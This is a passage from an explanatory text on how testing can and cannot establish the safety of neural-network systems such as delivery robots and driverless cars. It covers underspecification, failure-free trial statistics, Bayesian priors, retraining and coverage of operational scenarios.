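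Even with a good test set, many different networks can get the same score. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) trained groups of models with the same procedure, changing only the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. The models in a group scored alike on the standard test but differently on stress tests, which probe behaviour under particular conditions. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification because the training procedure and the standard test don't determine which of many equally high-scoring models the engineers get.

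A test score can easily hide such a difference. Suppose the courier's test set has 10,000 pictures, 20 of which show snow, and two networks each make 300 mistakes on the other 9,980. The first network gets every snow picture right, and the second gets every one wrong. Their scores are 97.0 and 96.8 percent, so an engineer would have little reason to suspect that the second network fails on snow pictures. If the test set had no snow pictures, the scores would be identical.

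Two programs can also pass the same tests and differ elsewhere, as the braking rules with correct and misplaced brackets did. But a reviewer can compare the two rules, see where they differ and write a test for that case. Engineers have to run two networks to find where they differ. They can train several networks and look for inputs on which the networks disagree, much as DeepXplore did, and each disagreement means that at least one network is wrong. Agreement is less informative, since networks trained only on bare roads may all make the same mistake in snow.

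### Near neighbours

Adversarial examples bear directly on the uniformity hypothesis. For a picture, the most natural group to try is the picture itself and everything very close to it. Byun and colleagues give the definition of robustness for such a group. A network $f$ is robust around an input $x$ if, for every input $x'$,

$$\|x - x'\| \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x),$$

where $\|x - x'\|$ is the distance between the two inputs and $\delta$ is a small number. If the answer for $x$ is correct and the small change shouldn't affect it, this is the uniformity hypothesis for a very narrow group, and a single adversarial example refutes it.

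Ren and colleagues illustrate this with a model that detects whether two questions mean the same thing. Changing "How" to "Htow" made no difference, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" turned the correct answer, "not equivalent", into "equivalent". A tester would naturally group these two typing errors together, so a test of the first would give false assurance about the second. Ordinary code can also treat neighbouring inputs differently, like the instruction that divides by $x - 3$ and fails only at 3. That exception is visible in the code, but the language model's code contains nothing about medicine.

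Failures found by adversarial attacks don't show how often a network will go wrong in normal use, because an attack algorithm searches for rare, slightly altered inputs that cause failure, while ordinary disturbances such as bad weather aren't selected that way. Byun and colleagues distinguish mistaking a mule for a donkey from mistaking a donkey for a cat after an adversary has altered the picture. They say it is unknown whether networks that resist such attacks also perform well when there is no adversary.

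Wiesbrock and Großmann's weaker hypothesis, that all the cases in a group have the same probability of failure, is therefore easier to defend. If a group is defined broadly enough, a few of its cases can fail without making its failure rate high. Underspecification is a bigger problem for this hypothesis. A group called "winter roads" that includes both ice and snow may have no single failure rate, and two networks with the same overall score may concentrate their failures in different groups. None of these experiments provides a way to divide the inputs that is known to avoid these problems.

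Engineers can still choose groups on other grounds and measure the failure rate in each, but the results apply only to the set of weights they tested. If they retrain the courier's network, even on the same data with only a new random seed, they need to measure every group again.

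## How much failure-free testing supports what claim

The rarer a failure is, the more testing it takes to measure its rate. A few hundred pictures are enough to show that a network misreads about 3 in 100. To be safe, a courier robot must hit people far less often than that, so an unsafe one may still pass every test its makers can run. The makers then need to know which failure rates this long run of successes rules out.

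### Thirty thousand deliveries

Suppose the robot fails on each delivery with the same probability $p$, and that the deliveries are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. The robot then has a probability of $1-p$ of completing one delivery safely, and $(1-p)^n$ of completing $n$ in a row. If $p$ is 1 in 10,000, its chance of 30,000 safe deliveries is $0.9999^{30{,}000}$, or about 5 percent, and a worse robot has an even smaller chance. So after 30,000 deliveries without a failure, testers can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. In general, $n$ trials without a failure support the claim that the failure probability is below $p$ with

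$$\text{confidence} = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

For 95 percent confidence, $n$ is roughly $3/p$, and for 99 percent it is roughly $4.6/p$. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives 46,000 failure-free trials for 99 percent confidence that the probability of failure is at most 1 in 10,000. He reports that engineers ran a test of this size on software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England.

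This kind of confidence describes how hard the test is for a bad robot to pass, not the probability that the robot is safe. If a factory made only robots that fail once in 10,000 deliveries, about one in twenty would pass, and every robot that passed would still be too dangerous.

Testers who decide in advance to accept one failure need about 47,400 deliveries, instead of 30,000, to support the same claim.

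A faulty program fails every time it receives the input that triggers the fault, but Littlewood argues that probability still applies because nobody knows when that input will next occur. The trials therefore have to be a random sample from the operational profile. If testers choose difficult scenarios instead, they can estimate the failure rate only if they also know how often such scenarios occur (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025, *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*).

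### Road deaths and flight control

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure rule to driverless cars in a 2016 report for RAND, an American research organisation. Crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. If each mile counts as a trial, a fleet has to drive 275 million miles without a death before it can show, with 95 percent confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. Reported injuries are more frequent, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same rule requires only about 3.9 million miles without an injury.

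Aviation sets much stricter targets. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and one failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate. By the zero-failure rule, those 10,000 copies would have to run for about 342 years without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the system meets the target. Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

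Systems that act rarely are faster to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program handled only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would fall to 16 days. But flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second.

The aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours isn't absurdly strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite an estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate would still have a 10 percent chance of such a failure over 30 years. They also show that, for an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for $t$ hours without a failure has an even chance of surviving another $t$ hours. Even odds of surviving a billion hours therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing. They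 conclude that engineers may well achieve such reliability but can't know they have until the product has seen a great deal of use.

In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) maintain that their basic message still holds. They object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as 1 in 10,000, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They accept that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. But as the number of trials grows, other doubts start to matter more, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the mechanism that marks each result as right or wrong makes mistakes.

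### Repairs and extrapolation

Most programs fail during testing, and engineers repair them. Reliability-growth models fit a curve to the improvement so far and use it to estimate the failure rate after the latest repair. This seems to avoid the need for the long final test.

Butler and Finelli applied a reliability growth model to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the aviation target requires a probability below about $3 \times 10^{-15}$ per input. If the trend continued, engineers would reach this level after removing 23 bugs. But the last of these bugs would cause a failure only about once in $10^{14}$ inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing. Using the model doesn't shorten the testing, because engineers have to find a bug before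 they can repair it.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the remaining faults are those that rarely cause one. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of running.

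The latest repair may also have introduced a new fault, and the earlier trend contains no information about it. For safety-critical software, Littlewood therefore recommends treating a repaired program as new and counting only the failure-free running since the last repair.

### Adding what engineers already know

If a hand-written program and a neural network each make 30,000 randomly selected deliveries without a failure, the trials support the same claim about both, because $(1-p)^n$ depends only on the failure probability $p$ and the number of trials $n$. Neither full MC/DC coverage of the program nor the network's lack of readable rules changes the number of trials needed. The two differ in what other evidence engineers can combine with the trials.

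Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before testing, and updates it with the test results. When tests produce few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior's exact shape, which engineers can rarely justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires engineers to specify less. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies a version of it to driverless cars. Engineers state how confident they are that the system meets a target, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with that belief.

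Suppose the courier's engineers aimed for one failure in 100,000 deliveries, and development evidence makes them 90 percent confident that they achieved it. They want to claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior can be pictured as a batch of 100 robots. Ninety are good and fail once in 100,000 deliveries on average. Ten are bad and fail once in 10,000, the lowest rate that violates the claim and therefore the hardest to detect. After 8,300 deliveries each, we would expect about 83 of the good robots and 4.4 of the bad ones to have had no failures. A robot with no failures therefore has a 95 percent chance (83 out of 87.4) of being good. So 8,300 deliveries are enough, compared with 30,000 under the zero-failure rule, although "confidence" means something different in each case.

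If $\theta$ is the prior confidence, $\varepsilon$ the target and $p$ the limit that the engineers want to claim, the confidence after $n$ safe deliveries is

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

A weak prior makes the test longer. The engineers need about 32,700 deliveries with 50 percent prior confidence and about 57,100 with 10 percent. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern in Kalra and Paddock's problem. The required mileage falls from 275 million to 69 million if an assessor is 90 percent confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, but rises to 476 million if the assessor is only 10 percent confident.

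Most of the confidence in these examples comes from the prior. The courier's 8,300 deliveries raise confidence only from 90 to 95 percent, and engineers who started at 95 percent wouldn't need to test at all. The prior also concerns a target ten times stricter than the claim, or a hundred times stricter for the cars. Anyone who accepts the shorter test therefore has to hold a strong belief about the system before the first trial.

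### Where a prior for a network could come from

For a coded system, Zhao and colleagues would base the prior on history, such as the share of similar programs, verified in a similar way, that turned out to have no safety faults. A short program can be free of faults, and reviews, traceability and proofs are evidence that it is. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules out this kind of prior for driverless cars, because their software relies on imperfect machine learning and can't be expected to be fault-free.

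A network's developers could point to their record instead. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for someone with no previous opinion, a development method that has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$ has a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ of succeeding next time. Eight successes would justify the courier's 90 percent. But a success here means a network that met the target of 1 in 100,000, and confirming that with 95 percent confidence takes about 300,000 safe deliveries for each of the eight networks. The new network also has to resemble the old ones in the relevant ways, which isn't guaranteed even when only the random seed differs.

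Zhao and colleagues suggest building the prior mainly on a safety subsystem, a simpler part that can stop the vehicle if the main software goes wrong. It may not need machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. Littlewood shows how much this could add. If a complex main system fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is an independent 1 percent chance that its simple backup contains any fault, the combined system fails at most once in a million demands, which is far beyond what most projects could show by testing.

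This works well for a reactor, where a simple backup can monitor a few measurements and shut the reactor down. It is harder for the courier. Engineers could probably verify a bumper switch that stops the robot on contact, but a backup that prevents contact has to recognise a child in time, which is the task the robot needed a network for.

### What has to stay the same

All these calculations assume that testers know the operational profile, that the trials are independent, that the system doesn't change and that someone recognises every failure. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that such assumptions are usually unwarranted for software. One of their examples is a program that works perfectly for 65,535 runs, then fails on the next because a counter overflows. Another program mishandles 29 February, so if someone had started it on 1 March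 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing, then failed on 29 February 2020. The industrial standard IEC 61508 accepts statistical evidence of this kind, but aviation's DO-178C doesn't.

The examples are a good warning, but they don't refute the formula. A random sample from the program's whole service life would include leap days and high counter values, but the testers sampled only part of it. In practice, they may not know which part they have missed. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of Zhao's co-authors defends the idealised calculation as a check on overoptimism, because evidence that is too weak for a claim even when every assumption holds is certainly too weak in practice.

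A change of environment can make the operational profile inaccurate even when the robot shows no visible change. Suppose the courier fails only in snow, on 1 percent of snowy deliveries. In a city where 0.5 percent of deliveries are snowy, it fails on average once in 20,000 deliveries and has a 22 percent chance of completing 30,000 test deliveries without a failure. In a city where 20 percent are snowy, the same robot fails on average once in 500. Retraining can also change the profile, because the robot's choices affect what it meets; for example, a courier that has learned to prefer footpaths to roads will meet more children and fewer lorries.

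Salako and Muhammad (2026) say in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that independence is at best approximate, because a vehicle's successive decisions may depend on one another. In an extreme case, deliveries might succeed or fail together in groups of ten. The 30,000 deliveries would then count as 3,000 trials, and would support a claim that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Moving to a snowier city can link more deliveries in this way, since one storm affects every robot on the street. Retraining creates a different dependence if engineers add failed test cases to the training data and then repeat the same tests. The network has learned from those cases, so passing them is poor evidence about new deliveries.

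Retraining violates the assumption that the system is unchanged, because the robot's failure-free record was collected with the old weights. A new environment has a similar effect even if the robot stays the same. Littlewood notes that testers can't run software in one environment and use these models to predict its reliability in another.

The claim also depends on recognising failures when they happen. If the robot's records miss half of its failures, 30,000 apparently clean deliveries can't support a failure-rate limit below 2 in 10,000. Salako and Muhammad describe another difficulty, with a component that monitors a vehicle and can make it brake. If the vehicle brakes and no accident follows, the safe outcome doesn't show whether braking was necessary. Engineers have to work out what would have happened without braking, and their answer depends on their model of the traffic. Salako and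 Muhammad also show that records which don't distinguish needless interventions from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. A retrained network may make new kinds of mistakes that the existing checks don't cover, and checks designed for bare roads may not detect a short slide on snow.

### No worse than the previous version

If every change restarted the count, a robot with monthly updates could never accumulate much evidence. But engineers often have reason to think that a new version, or a new city, is at least as safe as the old one. Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference to ask how much of the old evidence still counts given this belief.

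Their example starts with a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death. Together with the 90 percent prior, this is just enough to claim, with 95 percent confidence, that it is as safe as human drivers. The engineers then release a new version and want to make the same claim about it. The further miles they need depend on how sure they are that it is no worse:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
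|---|---|
| 100 percent | none |
| 99 percent | about 19 million |
| 80 percent | about 170 million |

One percent doubt that the new version is at least as safe as the old one requires 19 million miles of testing. With 20 percent doubt, the new version needs more testing than the original did, because the original started with a 90 percent prior and the new version has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse. More driving by the old version doesn't always help either. An extremely long clean record suggests that the old version was almost perfect, and a new version that is worse than that could still be too dangerous. With 20 percent doubt, beyond some point each extra safe mile by the old version increases the number of miles the new one needs.

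In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) apply a similar method to an unchanged car that moves from summer to winter driving in the same city. They assume 80 percent prior confidence in a target for each season, and 90 percent confidence that summer is no worse, since difficult scenarios make up 9 percent of summer driving and 14 percent of winter driving. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter evidence, confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 per scenario is about 84 percent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 90 percent, and more winter driving after that adds very little.

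Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues equate the 1,000 winter scenarios with about 120 summer ones. This seems low, because in their example the first 200 summer scenarios raise confidence by less than the winter evidence does. Either way, the 1,000 winter scenarios count for far fewer than 1,000 summer ones. Their analysis does not cover changes to the car's software, which they leave for future work.

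Retraining is the harder case because engineers need different grounds for claiming that the new network is no worse than the old one. Weather records can show that summer has fewer difficult scenarios, but no comparable record exists for a new set of weights. Engineers can run both networks on the same test set, but a set of 10,000 pictures is unlikely to reveal a new mistake that occurs once in 100,000 pictures. Salako and Muhammad mention a 2024 method that carries old evidence across a change when assessors have some prior confidence that the software is free of faults. This method suits a small coded component much better than a network.

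Companies can also limit how much depends on the claim while they collect evidence. Bishop and colleagues proposed a method in 2022, which Salako and Muhammad summarise. A company starts with a restricted deployment, uses conservative Bayesian inference to predict safe operation over a limited future period, and extends the prediction as safe driving accumulates. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports the view that such "confidence bootstrapping" is inevitable. Early passengers and other road users bear some of the risk of gathering the evidence, and they may bear it again after each retraining if the engineers can't justify using the earlier driving record as evidence for the retrained system.

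## Measuring coverage of operational situations

Random testing mostly covers common situations. Suppose it snows on 0.5 percent of the courier robot's deliveries, and the robot meets a child with a sledge on one snowy delivery in a hundred. In 30,000 random deliveries, we expect only one or two such meetings. Testers therefore also choose situations deliberately and stage them in a simulator or on a test track. To know how much they have covered, they need a list of the situations the robot could face.

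### Factors, levels and scenarios

Testers build such a list by choosing factors that could affect the robot and dividing each into levels. Weather might have the levels dry, wet, icy and snowy, and lighting might have daylight, dusk, street lamps and darkness. A situation combines one level of each factor. Checklists can help testers choose the factors. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) describes one from PEGASUS, a project on testing highly automated vehicles. The checklist sorts the driving environment into six layers, from road geometry to weather.

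Some combinations of conditions can't occur, such as fresh snow at 30°C, and testers have to exclude them so that they don't count as gaps. However, in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) point out that experts can often state the range of a factor but find many relations between factors almost impossible to define in advance. For example, a car's smallest turning circle depends on its speed, and an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather and visibility.

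They propose deriving the ODD from recorded data instead. Each recorded condition $i$ gives any other condition $x$ a score $\alpha_i(x)$, which is close to 1 if the two are very similar and falls towards 0 as they differ more. The scores combine as

$$\alpha(x) = 1-\prod_i \bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr),$$

and $x$ belongs to the ODD if $\alpha(x)$ reaches a threshold. If two records give scores of 0.5 and 0.4 and the others are too different to matter, the combined score is $1 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7$. With this method, a large region without data stays outside the ODD even if recorded points surround it. But the result depends on when and where people made the recordings. If the courier's makers recorded only from April to October, snow would fall outside the ODD.

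Many factors, such as speed, vary continuously, so engineers define scenarios in stages. They might start with a description in words, such as "a child runs out from behind a parked van". A logical scenario turns this into parameters with ranges. For example, the robot travels at 5 to 15 km/h, and the child is 3 to 20 metres away and runs at 1 to 4 metres per second. A concrete scenario fixes every value, for example at 12 km/h, 8 metres and 2.5 metres per second, so that a simulator can run it.

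Even this small logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones, so testers have to divide the ranges into bands and apply the uniformity hypothesis to each band. Band width is largely arbitrary, which Zhao and colleagues list among the reasons to doubt coverage figures for driving scenarios. For example, one test in every 5-metre band of distance gives full coverage if the bands are 5 metres wide, but only 20% if they are 1 metre wide.

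### Pairs instead of full combinations

Suppose the courier's testers choose ten factors with four levels each. There are $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations, and simulating each one for a minute would take about two years.

Pairwise coverage, a form of combinatorial testing, requires only that every pair of levels from two different factors occur together in at least one test, whatever the levels of the other eight factors. Ten factors with four levels each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has $4 \times 4 = 16$ combinations of levels, so there are 720 pairs of levels to cover. A single test covers 45 of them.

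At least 16 tests are necessary, because any two factors have 16 combinations of levels, and 28 are enough. A standard table of 16 tests covers every pair for only five four-level factors. The testers number the levels of each factor from 1 to 4, group their ten factors into five couples, and use the table to choose one level number per couple in each test, which both members take. Factors from different couples then meet in all 16 combinations, but members of the same couple meet only at equal numbers. Twelve more tests cover the unequal combinations. Every couple takes levels 1 and 2 in the first of these tests, levels 1 and 3 in the next, and so on.

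Testers can also ask for triples or larger combinations. With $k$ factors of $v$ levels each, the number of combinations of $t$ levels from different factors is

$$\binom{k}{t}\,v^t,$$

and $t$-way coverage is the share of these that appear in at least one test. The courier's factors have 7,680 triples, which need at least 64 tests, and 860,160 combinations of six, which need at least 4,096.

Kuhn and colleagues at NIST gave the main argument for stopping at a small $t$. They studied reports of past failures in software such as medical devices, web browsers and servers, and counted how many factors had to take particular values to trigger each failure. Most needed one or two, progressively fewer needed three to six, and none they examined needed more. If a new system's faults follow the same pattern, tests with full 6-way coverage will include a trigger for every fault while running only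 a small share of all combinations. The courier's slide needs little more than snow and grass, so pairwise tests would probably expose it if snow was on the list and the robot had to brake during the test.

This evidence comes from conventional software, where a failure often depends on a few conditions that a programmer wrote into the code. Whether it applies to networks is less clear. An image network combines thousands of pixel values and may respond to something that isn't among the factors, like the shade of red in the Department of Defense's example. Engineers also rarely consider combinations of as many as six factors. According to Mühlenstädt and Bause, they usually argue for coverage of driving situations one factor at a time, or for combinations of two or three.

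### Situations as boxes to tick

The factors so far describe how a test starts. A robot also gets into situations through its own actions, and Alexander and colleagues designed situation coverage to include these. In their example, a simulated car meets four types of road user: cars, bicycles, lorries and pedestrians. Roads can leave a junction in any of the four compass directions, which gives $2^4 - 1 = 15$ junction shapes. There are 19 items to cover if the car must meet each shape and each type of road user separately, and 60 if it must meet every type at every shape.

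The 60 boxes could help expose a car that predicts every vehicle will move like a car. It might start its turn while a long lorry is still clearing the junction, or pull out too soon behind a slow bicycle. But these failures also depend on the directions and timing of both vehicles, which aren't on the list, so testers could tick all 60 boxes without seeing either failure. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest filling each box perhaps ten times with random variations.

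Testers also need a rule for when a situation counts as covered. For what Alexander and colleagues call macro coverage, it is enough for the map to contain a crossroads and a lorry. Micro coverage requires the car to meet the lorry at the crossroads during the run, in a position where it must act to avoid breaking a traffic rule. Macro coverage is easy to plan, but tests can score well on it even if the lorry is always far from the car. Micro coverage is more informative but harder to achieve, because testers have to predict where everyone will go or keep generating runs until the right meeting occurs.

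One objection is that random tests weighted by how often situations really occur would miss only those too rare to matter. Alexander and colleagues reply that estimates of these frequencies will be at least slightly wrong. To safely ignore situations rarer than one in a million, testers might have to include every situation with an *estimated* frequency above one in 100 million.

### A simulated car and a mine drone

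Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, compared situation coverage with random testing. Their simulated car had to find a target on a road map without hitting other cars, leaving the road or needlessly crossing the centre line. They described each map by three distances: from the car's start to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the target to the previous junction. They divided each distance into six levels, giving $6 \times 6 \times 6 = 216$ combinations.

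The coverage-guided method generated 20,000 random maps but ran a map only if its box was still empty. It filled about 170 boxes, or 80 percent. The purely random method ran every map it generated. In the same computing time, it ran 218 maps and filled about 78 boxes, or 36 percent. Hawkins and Alexander ran each map seven times, each time with a different deliberate fault in the car, such as a halved range for detecting road markings. They repeated the comparison five times.

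Both methods found all seven faults, despite the large difference in coverage. On average, each guided map revealed 5.05 faults and each random map 4.50. But the random method ran more maps, so it detected faults about 980 times per repetition, compared with 860 for the guided method. In a further series of guided tests, with coverage between 38 and 68 percent, coverage accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation in how often runs revealed a fault.

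The seven faults were probably too easy to trigger for the experiment to separate the two methods. Hawkins and Alexander chose them from an original twenty for that ease, because the car's software was immature and about a third of runs included an accident even without a deliberate fault. The boxes may also have been a poor choice, since all three measures were distances. The guided method had its clearest advantage on two faults that affected only overtaking, probably because its maps had longer routes with more cars to overtake. Hawkins and Alexander expect situation coverage to do better with mature software and with faults that only several circumstances together can trigger, which is plausible, but they didn't test this in the experiment.

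Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025), in *SCALOFT*, applied situation coverage to a drone surveying a simulated mine. Their full description of the mine allowed thousands of combinations, so they started with five yes-or-no factors: whether the route turns a corner, has an obstacle on it or passes near a wall, whether the mine is dark, and whether a person is present. This makes $2^5 = 32$ situations. They injected three faults, and each led to a safety violation:

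- When the drone detected people three seconds late, it failed to slow down near a person.
- When it received a false collision signal every 20 seconds, it hit a wall.
- When it used too loose a threshold for having reached a waypoint, it went off course and collided.

The simulator and its safety checks can evidently expose such faults. It is unclear whether the 32 boxes helped, because Proma and colleagues did not compare them with random tests. Listing lighting as a factor did lead to a useful discovery, because the testers might not otherwise have tried complete darkness. In a completely dark mine, the drone used its depth camera to fly around a corner, then hit a bar.

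### Types of situation that nobody has seen

A coverage percentage describes only the situations on the list used to calculate it. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) checks driving recordings for 95 types of traffic conflict, such as leaving the road or turning across another vehicle's path, taken from a large American study of human drivers. People label a small sample of scenes, and a large model that handles both images and text learns from them and labels many more. A smaller model then learns to predict the labels from data the vehicle's software has already computed. Engineers can use the smaller model to find out, with little computation, which of the 95 types are rare or missing in their recordings. It would not detect other types, though, and driverless cars may well get into conflicts that human drivers don't.

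Mühlenstädt and Bause describe a method that can reveal some of these gaps. They turn each traffic scene into a graph, with road users as points and relations such as "following" or "oncoming" as links, and search it for patterns that experts defined in advance. A road user who fits none of the patterns suggests that the list of patterns is incomplete. They also train a neural network to place similar scenes close together, so that unusual scenes stand out.

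Statistics can estimate how much is still missing. I. J. Good published the basic method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing, and ecologists use it to estimate how many species they have yet to find. Suppose the courier's makers sort 10,000 random encounters into 300 types, 20 of which occurred only once. Now take one encounter out of the log and check whether its type appears among the other 9,999. It will be missing only if the encounter was one of those 20. So 0.2 percent of encounters would have been new compared with the rest of the log, and the next encounter has about the same chance of being new. If $f_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once in $n$ encounters, then

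$$P(\text{next encounter is of a new type}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

The statistician Anne Chao later derived a related estimate, that the number of unseen types is probably at least $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_2$ is the number of types that occurred exactly twice. With ten such types in the courier's log, at least 20 types would remain unseen.

Both estimates assume that future encounters come from the same operational profile, so we can't use a summer log to estimate how many new types will appear in winter. They also depend on how finely people divide encounters into types. If every encounter counts as a separate type, the formula gives a probability of 1 that the next one will be new. Even a good estimate predicts only how often the robot will meet something new, not whether the robot will handle it.

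### From filled boxes to the right proportions

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to show that the data for a learned component are both complete and representative. Complete data include the relevant combinations of conditions in the ODD, and representative data follow the expected distribution. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) observes that most research has focused on completeness, and proposes a way to measure representativeness.

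The two can conflict. Suppose dry, wet, icy and snowy weather make up 60, 30, 8 and 2 percent of the courier's deliveries, and the testers run a quarter of their tests in each. They have covered every kind of weather, but in the wrong proportions. Stefani and colleagues measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $P(x)$ is the expected share of condition $x$ and $Q(x)$ is its share in the data. The divergence is zero if the two distributions match. For the courier's tests it is about 0.44, which counts as "poor" on the guideline scale that Stefani and colleagues suggest.

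One test of the measure used nearly two million rows of data from simulated flights, in which neural networks advised an aircraft how to avoid another one. One factor was the difference in altitude between the aircraft, from 2,800 feet below to 2,800 feet above, divided into 100 bands. The data filled about 90 percent of the bands, but most of it lay within 500 feet of zero, while the expected distribution was a much broader bell curve. The divergence between the two distributions was 1.04, so the data failed on this factor, for which the limit is 0.5.

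The expected distribution may be partly at fault. Stefani and colleagues had no suitable flight records, so they based it on expert judgement, and they concede that real encounters tend to involve small altitude differences. The rating also depends on the measure used. Cramér's V, which summarises the overall size of the mismatch, rated the same altitude data "good" because it is less sensitive to empty bands. A standard chi-squared test was unhelpful because, with so much data, it rejected even a factor that matched its expected distribution almost perfectly.

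Stefani and colleagues also check one factor at a time, so the courier's tests would pass with the right shares of snow and darkness even if all the snow tests took place in daylight.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026), a technical report from a testing company, proposes modelling how the factors vary together. Because storing a probability for every combination would be unmanageable, engineers state how common each level of a factor is overall and describe the dependencies with simple functions, for example that snow becomes likelier as the temperature falls. An algorithm then calculates the joint probabilities, and testers can draw test cases from the result.

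Wiesbrock uses the example of a network that recognises 85 percent of dogs and 95 percent of cats to show why test data should reflect how often each situation occurs in operation. The network's measured accuracy is 94 percent on a test set of 100 dogs and 900 cats, but 86 percent on one of 900 dogs and 100 cats. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there would be 90.7 percent. Wiesbrock also objects to purely combinatorial test sets because they ignore how often each combination occurs. That is a good reason not to treat the pass rate on such a set as an estimate of accuracy, but these sets can still be useful for finding failures.

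Testers can also correct the result from an existing test set. The first tester could weight the dog result by 3/7 and the cat result by 4/7, which gives 90.7 percent without any new pictures. The corrected figure is less certain than one from 1,000 randomly chosen pictures, because it relies heavily on only 100 dogs.

A representative average can still hide poor performance for one group. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a system is allowed to miss at most one in 100 million people on a railway track. If it misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and one in 50 million with dark skin, and the groups are equally large, the average is almost exactly at the limit, but people with dark skin face twice the permitted risk. Wiesbrock therefore applies the limit to each group separately. The same reasoning would justify applying it separately to snowy conditions, even if snow is rare.

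### Whether coverage lowers the risk

The courier's testers must decide whether to run 2 percent of their tests in snow, as in real use, or 25 percent. Zhao and colleagues compare these two approaches by how safe a vehicle would be after engineers repaired the faults the tests found. In the simplest version of their model, the vehicle has a single fault, which causes failure in a fraction $q$ of random drives. If any test triggers the fault, engineers remove it completely.

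After $t$ random tests, the expected probability of failure is

$$q(1-q)^t,$$

because the fault remains only if every test missed it. Scenario-based testing runs $t_i$ tests of each logical scenario $i$. If each of those tests has a probability $d_i$ of triggering the fault, the expected probability of failure is

$$q\prod_i (1-d_i)^{t_i}.$$

Suppose a fault affects one drive in 100,000, and the testers can run 100,000 tests. Random testing misses the fault with probability $0.99999^{100{,}000}$, or about 37 percent. The testers could instead divide driving into 100 logical scenarios and run 1,000 tests of each. If the fault occurs in only one scenario, the chance of finding it depends on how common that scenario is. If the scenario makes up 0.1 percent of driving, the fault must affect one in 100 of its drives, and 1,000 tests will almost certainly find it. If the scenario makes up half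 of all driving, the fault affects only one in 50,000 of its drives, so 1,000 tests will probably miss it.

The table gives the probability of missing the fault. In the last column, the testers spend half their budget on random tests and divide the other half equally among the scenarios.

| Faulty scenario's share of driving | Random tests | Equal tests per scenario | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
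| 0.1 percent | 37% | 0.004% | 0.4% |
| 1 percent | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 50 percent | 37% | 98% | 60% |

Testing every scenario equally often is better than random testing if the faulty scenario makes up less than 1 percent of driving, because that scenario then gets more tests than it would from random driving. Above 1 percent, random testing is better. Testers don't know in advance which scenario contains the fault, so splitting the budget between the two methods is a reasonable compromise. The split still finds nearly all such faults in rare scenarios and misses fewer in common ones than equal testing does.

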